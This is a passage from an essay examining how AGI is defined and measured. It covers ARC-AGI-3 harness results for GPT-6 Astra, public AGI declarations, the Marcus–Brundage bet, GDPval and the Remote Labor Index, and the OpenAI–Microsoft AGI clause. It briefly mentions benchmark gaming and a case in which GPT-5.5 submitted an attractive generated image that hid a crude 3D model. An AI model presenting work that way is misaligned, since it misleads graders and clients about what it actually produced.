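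The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game works and what the goal is, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and that people can solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. The foundation counts actions because they show how much experience a player needed.

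### One model with two scores

Leading models at first scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize tested the same model in both, at six settings for how much it reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
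| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier work. Switching to the adapter raised Astra's score by at least 35 percentage points at every setting. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

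OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers complained that the result depended on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason to use the standard score when comparing different companies' models, but a weaker reason to use it when comparing Astra with people, because the people who played the games could remember what they had just been thinking. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* makes the same comparison with human memory.

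ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. But it also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where the model itself has to choose what to write down. On that view, Astra's score of 62.7% is evidence that it falls short of AGI.

Astra's learning within the games was more impressive than either total. At the maximum setting with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. By other measures, Astra was much less efficient. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, while the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000. Astra would match the human cost per game only if the test had almost 1,500 games, and it has far fewer.

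A third harness let Astra write and run its own code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and track moving guards. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games are small, with fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas a real project can change halfway through and may have no clear end. An AGI would need to be able to solve such games, but solving them doesn't show that a system could handle a real project. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, told Information Age that the games measure one specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test". According to Infobae, Melanie Mitchell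 had already said that the earlier ARC puzzles don't reflect what people mean by general intelligence.

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This makes it especially hard to prove that a system is AGI, because no finite set of games can cover every skill, and a single skill that people can learn and the system can't is enough to disprove it. The foundation accepts this in practice by replacing its tests as models solve them, and it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

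### The claims of September 2026

Brockman said of Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also suggested that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Business Standard pointed out that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim that Astra was AGI. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, and mentioned that OpenAI had used 100,000 of his company's chips. The Next Web (2026) called this the flattest statement yet from a chief executive of his standing about a specific model, and noted that he hadn't built the model.

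Huang's September post was his third declaration that AGI had arrived, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had at least relied on a definition suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, the creation of a business worth $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), he told Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." His September post didn't mention the billion-dollar company.

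The AGI Society, which is connected with the annual AGI conference, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* on 10 September 2026. The Society noted that neither of the two men had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It tried to supply these by comparing the public evidence about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed.

The society had no results from Astra itself for two of the best-known tests, the Turing Test and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. For both tests, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Newer models usually do better than older ones, but applying those results to Astra is still an inference.

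Astra did take many recent tests, but most of them have no pass mark. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It also reported 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires a model to automate a workflow with several steps. The mathematics score is close to a pass by any standard. Nobody has said what score an AGI would need on the other tests, so those results can't be counted as passes or failures. Measurements of paid work are needed to tell whether such scores mean that a system can do people's jobs.

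Other proposed tests had no result for Astra. Some need a body, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Scientific American, people often attribute this test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Astra's lack of a result here matters only to someone whose definition of AGI includes physical work. Overall, the society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

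Its comparison also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. As the AGI Society says, abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. If a company sold a service in which five models made up for one another's weaknesses, a customer could reasonably call the whole service AGI, but the claim about Astra is narrower because it concerns a single model.

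The economist Basil Halperin would look at the bond market instead. If investors expected AI to produce much faster growth, he told Roytburg, interest rates after inflation should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little. Yields on long-term US government bonds have tended to fall slightly around major model releases. This is useful evidence that investors don't expect an imminent economic transformation, but poor evidence about what Astra can do, because Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that even a very capable system will take decades to change the economy.

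### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he said Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". But he also described the model, Astra, as pretty impressive and, by multiple reports, a genuine advance, in a passage gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

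Marcus judged Astra by a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the list in December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, as the basis of a bet. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, someone in Brundage's place who cared only about money would need to be at least 91% confident of winning. Both agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

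They described four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film well enough to laugh at the right moments, understanding a new novel, writing an accurate short biography, and picking up almost any new video game within a few hours. Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. AI would have to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

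The list avoids several of the usual ambiguities. It leaves out physical work, allows about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task, and forbids using ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges will decide the result. The mathematics task is now quite specific, since an AI should succeed on all 20 papers from different areas of the subject. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to this task but doesn't complete it.

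The pass mark is very high, though, and hardly any human could reach it. Only six of the tasks are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert, so a system that did all six perfectly would still have to do two of the other four to pass. Roytburg says the list makes the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but it includes writing an Oscar-winning screenplay, which very few well-educated adults can do.

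Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. He made this quick judgement three days after the launch, before any panel had considered the matter. It also looks cautious compared with his earlier forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Even if Astra could do four or five, it would be a long way from eight.

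Forrester, a research and advisory company, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts because he had helped to write the psychometric definition and then judged Astra by a list that partly describes superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair, because the list predates the definition by about ten months, so he didn't invent it to exclude Astra. But he has endorsed two standards that could lead to different conclusions, since a system that matched a well-educated adult on all ten psychological abilities might well fail the bet.

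Forrester declared that AGI was here. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It also described a first stage, "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester found that Astra barely met the criteria for this stage and was weakest at collaboration.

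Forrester sensibly published the criteria a year in advance, which prevented it from adjusting them to fit the result. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision lacks most of the breadth and autonomy in Forrester's own main definition. Forrester also uses "competent AGI" for something much weaker than DeepMind does. A reader who knew only the phrase might conclude that Astra had outperformed half of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks.

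### Earlier announcements

Others had announced that AGI was here before Brockman and Huang did. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim about large language models in general. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen made it about o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. By January 2026 Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and in February other writers argued that AI had already reached human-level general intelligence. Whether each claim is true depends on which definition of AGI is used.

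| Claim | True if AGI means | False if AGI means |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 | A system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | A system as good as the middle-ranking skilled adult at most of them |
| Cowen on o3, April 2025 | A system that answers hard questions on most subjects better than most people | A system that finishes long projects without help |
| Ball on Claude Opus 4.5, by January 2026 | A system that outperforms people at most valuable tasks, taken one at a time | A system you would rather hire than a person for almost any job |
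| The claim of February 2026 | A system with high scores on tests in many fields | A system that copes flexibly with unfamiliar situations in the real world |
| Huang, March 2026 | A system that can build a business briefly worth $1 billion | A system with the full range of human cognitive skills |
| Brockman and Huang on Astra, September 2026 | Forrester's first stage | Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks |

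Agüera y Arcas has the most developed argument for the generous reading. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains access to everything else. People don't depend on language in this way, since someone who loses the ability to speak after a brain injury may still play chess or compose music. He replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. His argument explains why a model that predicts words can attempt so many things, but it doesn't establish how well the model does them.

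Cowen relied on his own impression of o3. He invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. This is a fair challenge to anyone who raises their requirements after every advance, but a model can be brilliant in a conversation and still be unable to run a project for a month. Cowen also thought that AGI's arrival would not be much of a social event, so he could apply the term generously without predicting sudden upheaval.

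The dispute about Claude Opus 4.5 was odder because both sides appealed to the same definition. Ball said the model at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence. She accepted that AI agents could beat experts on self-contained tasks, but said they still lagged behind people at learning on the job and remembering things flexibly, and so did worse on long, open-ended projects. Her example was that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. An AI could fail at that and still outperform people at most work, but the weakness behind the failure would affect a great many jobs. The charter doesn't specify whether "work" means separate tasks or whole jobs, and someone who counts tasks will reach Ball's conclusion sooner.

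Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Nature* to the claim of February 2026. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that language models do well on benchmarks, write fluently about many subjects and have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They deny that this amounts to general intelligence, which they associate with flexibility in the real world, and point out that developers can often game benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection, because ARC Prize keeps some of its games private and each game is new to the player. Astra's results there are better evidence of flexibility than a high mark on a familiar kind of exam, although a game with fixed rules is much more predictable than a workplace.

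## Measurements of paid work and the meaning of "most human labour"

The labour definition makes paid work the test of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires systems to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". To check whether a system meets this definition, someone has to decide which work counts, how to add it up, how good the results must be, what they may cost, and how much people may help. They also have to decide whether being able to do the work is enough, or whether employers must actually use the system.

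### Which work counts

How much human labour a purely digital tool could do depends heavily on how much work needs a body. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) classified US occupations by whether people could do them at home. It found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages.

Both figures are below half, so a digital tool that did every one of these jobs would still not do most labour, whether one counts jobs or wages. Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper limit, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* Working from home is only a rough stand-in for digital work, since a tailor can sew at home, but it shows how hard it would be for a machine that can't do physical work to do "most" human labour.

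The answer can change if one counts tasks instead of jobs. People in physical jobs also do some digital work, such as updating patient records or writing building quotations, so a tool could do a minority of jobs and still do most of the work. Suppose all jobs have equal hours and the tool does all the work in the 37% of jobs that people can do at home. To reach half of all hours, it would have to do another 13 percentage points, which is about 21% of the hours in the other jobs. The jobs that can be done at home account for 46% of wages, so to reach half of all work measured by wages, it would have to do only four more points, or about 7% of the work in the other jobs.

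These figures are for one rich country. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 others and found that lower-income economies had a smaller share of jobs that people could do at home. A tool that could do most American labour might therefore do much less than half of the world's.

A share of jobs is also different from a share of output. In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman warn that home-based jobs and other jobs probably depend on each other. An architect's drawings are worth little if nobody can build the house, and even if the drawings were almost free, the cost of building would remain.

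The choice of date can also reverse the result. Most labour in 1800 was farming, so a robot that could do every farming job and nothing else could do most human labour by the standard of that year, but only a few per cent of the labour in a rich country today.

If the weights are wages, even a recent choice of date for them affects the result, because automation changes what employers pay for. Suppose employers spend $60 of every $100 in wages on digital work and $40 on physical work. If AI then does all the digital work for a tenth of the price and nothing else changes, employers spend $6 on digital work and still spend $40 on physical work. AI does 60% of the work by the old weights but only 13% by the new ones. If the weights were always up to date, a system could fail to meet the definition because it had made so much work cheap.

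### Tasks and whole jobs

A system can also succeed at most tasks but fail to complete most jobs. Suppose a job has ten tasks and the system succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the successes are independent, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the whole job 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each task about 99% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The system would complete 90% of jobs if all its failures fell in the same 10% of jobs, perhaps because those clients sent unreadable files, but it would complete none if every job contained exactly one failure. A 90% success rate on tasks is therefore compatible with completing anywhere from 0% to 90% of jobs, and testing tasks separately can't show where in that range the system falls. If the system also checked its work and fixed half its mistakes, it would succeed at 95% of tasks and,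 with independent successes, complete about 60% of jobs.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, measures AI's performance task by task. It uses more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It found that AI had mostly improved steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This suggests that AI's progress within office work is less jagged than famous examples imply. But the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so its success rates don't measure the share of all work that AI can do.

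### GDPval

OpenAI's test of paid work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also counts tasks. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total wages, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This is looser than Dingel and Neiman's rule, which required that people could do the whole job at home.

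Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and the average task would take a professional about seven hours. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a possible client, using a price list and international health standards.

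For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared AI's work with a human expert's. They weren't told which was which, but xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham report, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. GPT-5.5 later scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

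Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of comparisons, and so win or tie 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60%, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it did clearly better than the professionals. But human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the result depends a good deal on who does the grading.

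Some evidence also suggests that these scores overstate the models' abilities. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for AI developers, tested models on new tasks in the style of GDPval. On Mercor's *OTS Held-Out GDPval Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on OpenAI's public tasks but 62.9% on Mercor's extended set. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has the lowest public score of the five models listed but the highest score on Mercor's tasks. Harder tasks could explain why all the scores fell, but they less easily explain why the order changed. The order may have changed because some developers had trained their models on material resembling the public tasks. However, Mercor is not a neutral judge, since its business benefits if developers need new tasks.

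This comparison with professionals has also become harder to track over time. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) use a variant of GDPval scored in Elo, the rating system used in chess, which ranks the models but doesn't show whether the best one matches a professional. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra two months later had no GDPval score.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index*, mostly work that freelancers on the website Upwork had already done. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and cost $633, but a few large ones raise these averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another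 is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The score, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the freelancer by this standard. The AI is always compared with work that successfully completed the project, so a second freelancer given the same brief would probably not score 100% either.

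Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails, as in RLI. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best system in the first round, an AI agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Among the failed projects, 45.6% had amateurish work and 35.7% had something missing, such as the end of a video. Less than a year later, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score had risen sixfold, although the newer models also had better software and more time. The test's organisers published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged that a client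 would have rejected all three. One was a ring that looked much better than earlier attempts but still had unprofessional-looking prongs.

The Center for AI Safety's results also bear on the ten-task example. The models' success rate stayed level or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. If projects were chains of independent steps, it would have fallen, because longer projects would have more chances to go wrong. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. For freelance projects, then, multiplying the success rates of individual tasks may be a poor way to predict success on the whole project.

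### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3% of RLI projects. Someone who saw only one of these results might think AI could already do most digital work or almost none of it, depending on which one they saw.

The main reason is probably that the tests cover different work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which people deliver as text or office documents. The RLI leans heavily towards images, video, sound and 3D models, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the results on a web page. Language models are trained on much more text than other media. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in the RLI were also limited to less capable programs because they worked on Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop.

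Brand and Burnham also mention the length of the projects, which take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. This was reasonable in February 2026, but it looks less convincing now that the Center for AI Safety has found no drop in success on longer projects.

Combining the two figures requires deciding how much each kind of work is worth. GPT-5.5's overall score would be about 46% if the economy consisted half of GDPval's work and half of the RLI's, and about 77% if GDPval's share were 90%. Neither mixture is realistic, because each test leaves out a great deal of work. GDPval excludes work that depends on communication between people, and the RLI excludes projects that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring.

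A third test, APEX-Agents, more closely resembles work in an untidy office. It gives AI assignments in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, along with folders full of irrelevant files. The best score was 30% in February 2026 and 49.6% by June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). These assignments take people only about two hours, so some short tasks are harder for AI than GDPval's day-long ones. But an AI grades the answers from a checklist, which makes the scores hard to compare with those from the other two tests.

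AI graders can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one for the RLI and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI grader then estimated that GPT-5.5 completed 17.9% of projects, almost three times the figure from human graders. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader could see only by opening the file. A quality standard for AGI therefore has to specify who judges the work and how closely they inspect it.

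### Cost and human help

A system that did excellent work for ten times a person's wage wouldn't replace many people. For the RLI, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other new models up to $50. Fable 5 succeeds less than one time in six, so if it always spent the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The true cost is lower, since most attempts presumably stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results.

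Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call autoflation, which leaves out the cost of failed attempts. It compares the original price of all the projects with the price if clients used AI wherever it succeeds and freelancers everywhere else. If ten projects cost $600 each, and an AI charges $50 per attempt and succeeds at two, the total falls from $6,000 to $4,900, a saving of 18%. But a client who didn't know in advance which two would succeed would pay for all ten attempts, reducing the saving to 12% before the cost of checking the results.

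Patwardhan and colleagues considered a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert tries the AI, checks the result and does the task without it if the result isn't good enough. Suppose checking takes an hour. On average, a seven-hour task would take the expert about two hours with an AI that succeeds 85% of the time, and a 29-hour project would take about 25 hours with one that succeeds 16% of the time. The expert saves time in both cases, but the AI does most of the work only in the first.

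Besides checking the AI's work, someone has to work out what needs doing and explain it. Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews and came with all the context the AI needed, whereas employees often have to find this context themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. But the format also puts AI at a disadvantage, because it gets only one attempt and can't ask the client to clarify vague instructions. A fair comparison would let the person and the AI ask the same questions.

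### Ability and adoption

If new technology spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, AI might be able to do most work long before employers use it that way. Patwardhan and colleagues measured ability because statistics about adoption lag behind it. The survey question about full automation of labour (FAOL) was also about feasibility, not adoption.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless finds that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, with adoption reaching close to 53% of the population within three years of the technology's public release. But this figure includes people who ask a chatbot for recipes, so it is weak evidence of how much labour AI does.

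Heavy use at work doesn't prove that output has risen either. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its internal use of AI agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, measured by the amount of text the models processed. The company added that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress, which is right, because an agent that tries the same thing 20 times processes more text than one that succeeds on the first try.

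Layoffs are closer to what people fear, but they are hard to interpret. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than one job in a thousand in the United States. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses firms that stopped hiring instead of cutting jobs.

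A model could match professionals on most of GDPval's tasks while almost everybody kept their job. One explanation is slow adoption, and another is that the tests don't measure whole jobs. Brand and Burnham think even perfect scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over a profession. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Both explanations are probably partly true, but we can't tell from employment figures alone how much each one matters. An employer could test this by giving AI all of a worker's assignments for several months, including the badly explained ones.

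### A sample specification

The table below illustrates one way to make the labour definition checkable. It is not an established standard, and readers could reasonably disagree with any line of it.

| Choice | Sample setting | Effect of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|
| System | One product, sold with its harness | Combining rival products would make the test easier |
| Unit of work | An assignment that a manager would hand over and accept or reject as a whole | Small tasks would be easier; whole jobs would rule out any job with a physical part |
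| Work included | All paid work in the United States, including physical work | Counting only computer work would be easier, but would not support a claim about most labour |
| Year | 2025 | Updating the year would reduce the weight of work that AI had made cheap |
| Weights | The wages people earned for each assignment | Counting hours would require about three times as much of the work in physical jobs |
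| Share | More than half | A much larger share would probably require robots |
| Quality | Clients who don't know who did the work accept it as often as a median professional's | Requiring AI to match the best expert would be much harder |
| Cost | No more than the professional's pay, including failed attempts and checking | With no limit, an expensive demonstration could qualify |
| Human help | The instructions and answers a new employee would get, but no corrections | Allowing corrections would count some of the human's work as the AI's |
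| Ability or adoption | Success in trials on a random sample of assignments | Requiring adoption would make the result depend on laws and habits |

Doing "most" human labour is a high standard for a digital tool. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, the tool would have to do all the work in jobs that people can do at home, plus about 7% of the rest, measured by wages. If it failed at a tenth of the home-based work, it would have to do about 16% of the rest. None of the tests above measures whether a tool meets this standard. GDPval covers many occupations but uses self-contained tasks, while the RLI uses real projects from a narrow part of the economy. A proper trial would also be expensive, since GDPval's graders needed over an hour for each comparison.

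The specification leaves out unpaid labour, such as raising children and looking after elderly relatives. It also leaves out other countries and kinds of work that appeared after 2025. It requires the system to learn from experience only where an assignment depends on it, so a system could qualify without meeting Chollet's definition of AGI. Because it tests assignments one at a time, it misses some of what employers pay people for, such as noticing a problem that nobody assigned or being answerable next year for a decision made today.

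## When contracts, courts and laws relied on the word

Making the labour definition checkable requires about ten decisions, including which year's work counts and who judges the results. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that relied on the definition but settled hardly any of these questions. The omissions did little harm while AGI seemed far off. But as OpenAI's products improved, Microsoft's rights to them came to depend on what counted as AGI, which only OpenAI could decide.

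### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become an ordinary product company. Its compromise was to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to the July announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The deal did not cover AGI itself. Giving one investor the commercial rights to AGI would have been awkward for OpenAI, whose stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity.

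The contract therefore needed a definition of AGI. The public learned its wording only when the agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, with "systems" changed to "a system". The singular might have mattered in a dispute, because if OpenAI had built one model that wrote software, another that drafted contracts and a third that answered customers, Microsoft could have argued that none of them was AGI by itself.

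OpenAI's board alone could decide when the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would then have ended. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. It had reason to worry, because the term was vague and OpenAI stood to gain from the decision.

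A later agreement reportedly dealt with this by defining AGI in terms of profit. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors about a 2023 deal. Under that deal, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits, about $100 billion, owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI had capped what those investors could earn, so Microsoft wouldn't lose its rights until the technology could generate all the profit Microsoft was due.

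That was sensible protection for an investor, but profits are a poor measure of general ability. An advertising system might earn $100 billion without being able to do any other job, and a system that could do every office job might earn very little if rivals sold the same thing at cost.

The test was also less precise than the $100 billion figure suggests, because it reportedly concerned the ability to generate profits, not profits already earned. At $5 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed 20 years to earn that much, but after two years it could have argued that its systems were clearly capable of earning the rest. Microsoft could have replied that this forecast was too optimistic. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the agreement was so opaque, and the sums so large, that a contractual dispute was almost inevitable, but the two companies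 renegotiated instead.

### The panel and the end of the clause

Under the new terms of October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. The Decoder found it ironic that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before it became central to this deal. But the term was already in a contract signed six years earlier, and both companies still had to decide what would happen to the rights that depended on it.

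The panel removed the conflict of interest, but the definition was still ambiguous. Independent experts could disagree about whether "most work" means most tasks or most jobs, and whether an AI that needs an expert to check its results is "highly autonomous". Their verdict would have been fairer than the board's, but not much easier to predict.

In one place the companies did choose a measurable quantity, computing power, which engineers can estimate without first agreeing on whether a model is intelligent. According to Microsoft (2025), if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI added that these limits were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

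On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own arrangement still stood. Microsoft's copy says that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed, but it doesn't give the definition. An outsider who had read both the charter and the report about $100 billion couldn't tell which of those two definitions, if either, was the unchanged one.

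Two months later, on 27 April, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage of revenue but subject to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. The table compares what would have happened under each set of terms if OpenAI had declared AGI in 2027 and, where required, the panel had agreed.

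| What Microsoft had | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products | Continues through 2032, including models that count as AGI | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | End | Microsoft's licence is already non-exclusive |
| Rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | End in 2027 instead of 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends, although some payments may arrive later | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |

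Under the October terms, Microsoft would no longer have lost everything if AGI were declared, but the declaration would still have determined several years of payments. Under the April terms, a declaration seems to have no effect. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and so did The Verge. They are probably right, but this is an inference. The phrase applies only to the revenue payments, and the announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so the full contract could still contain some condition about AGI.

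With each revision, the companies tied fewer consequences to AGI and more to things an accountant could check, such as a year, a percentage and a cap. By September 2026, when Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, he could offer this as a personal opinion. In 2024, a formal decision by OpenAI's board that it had reached AGI could have ended its largest investor's rights.

### Musk's lawsuits

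Musk helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. On 29 February 2024, he sued the company in a California state court for breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, among other claims. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), he also asked the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so this finding would have excluded GPT-4.

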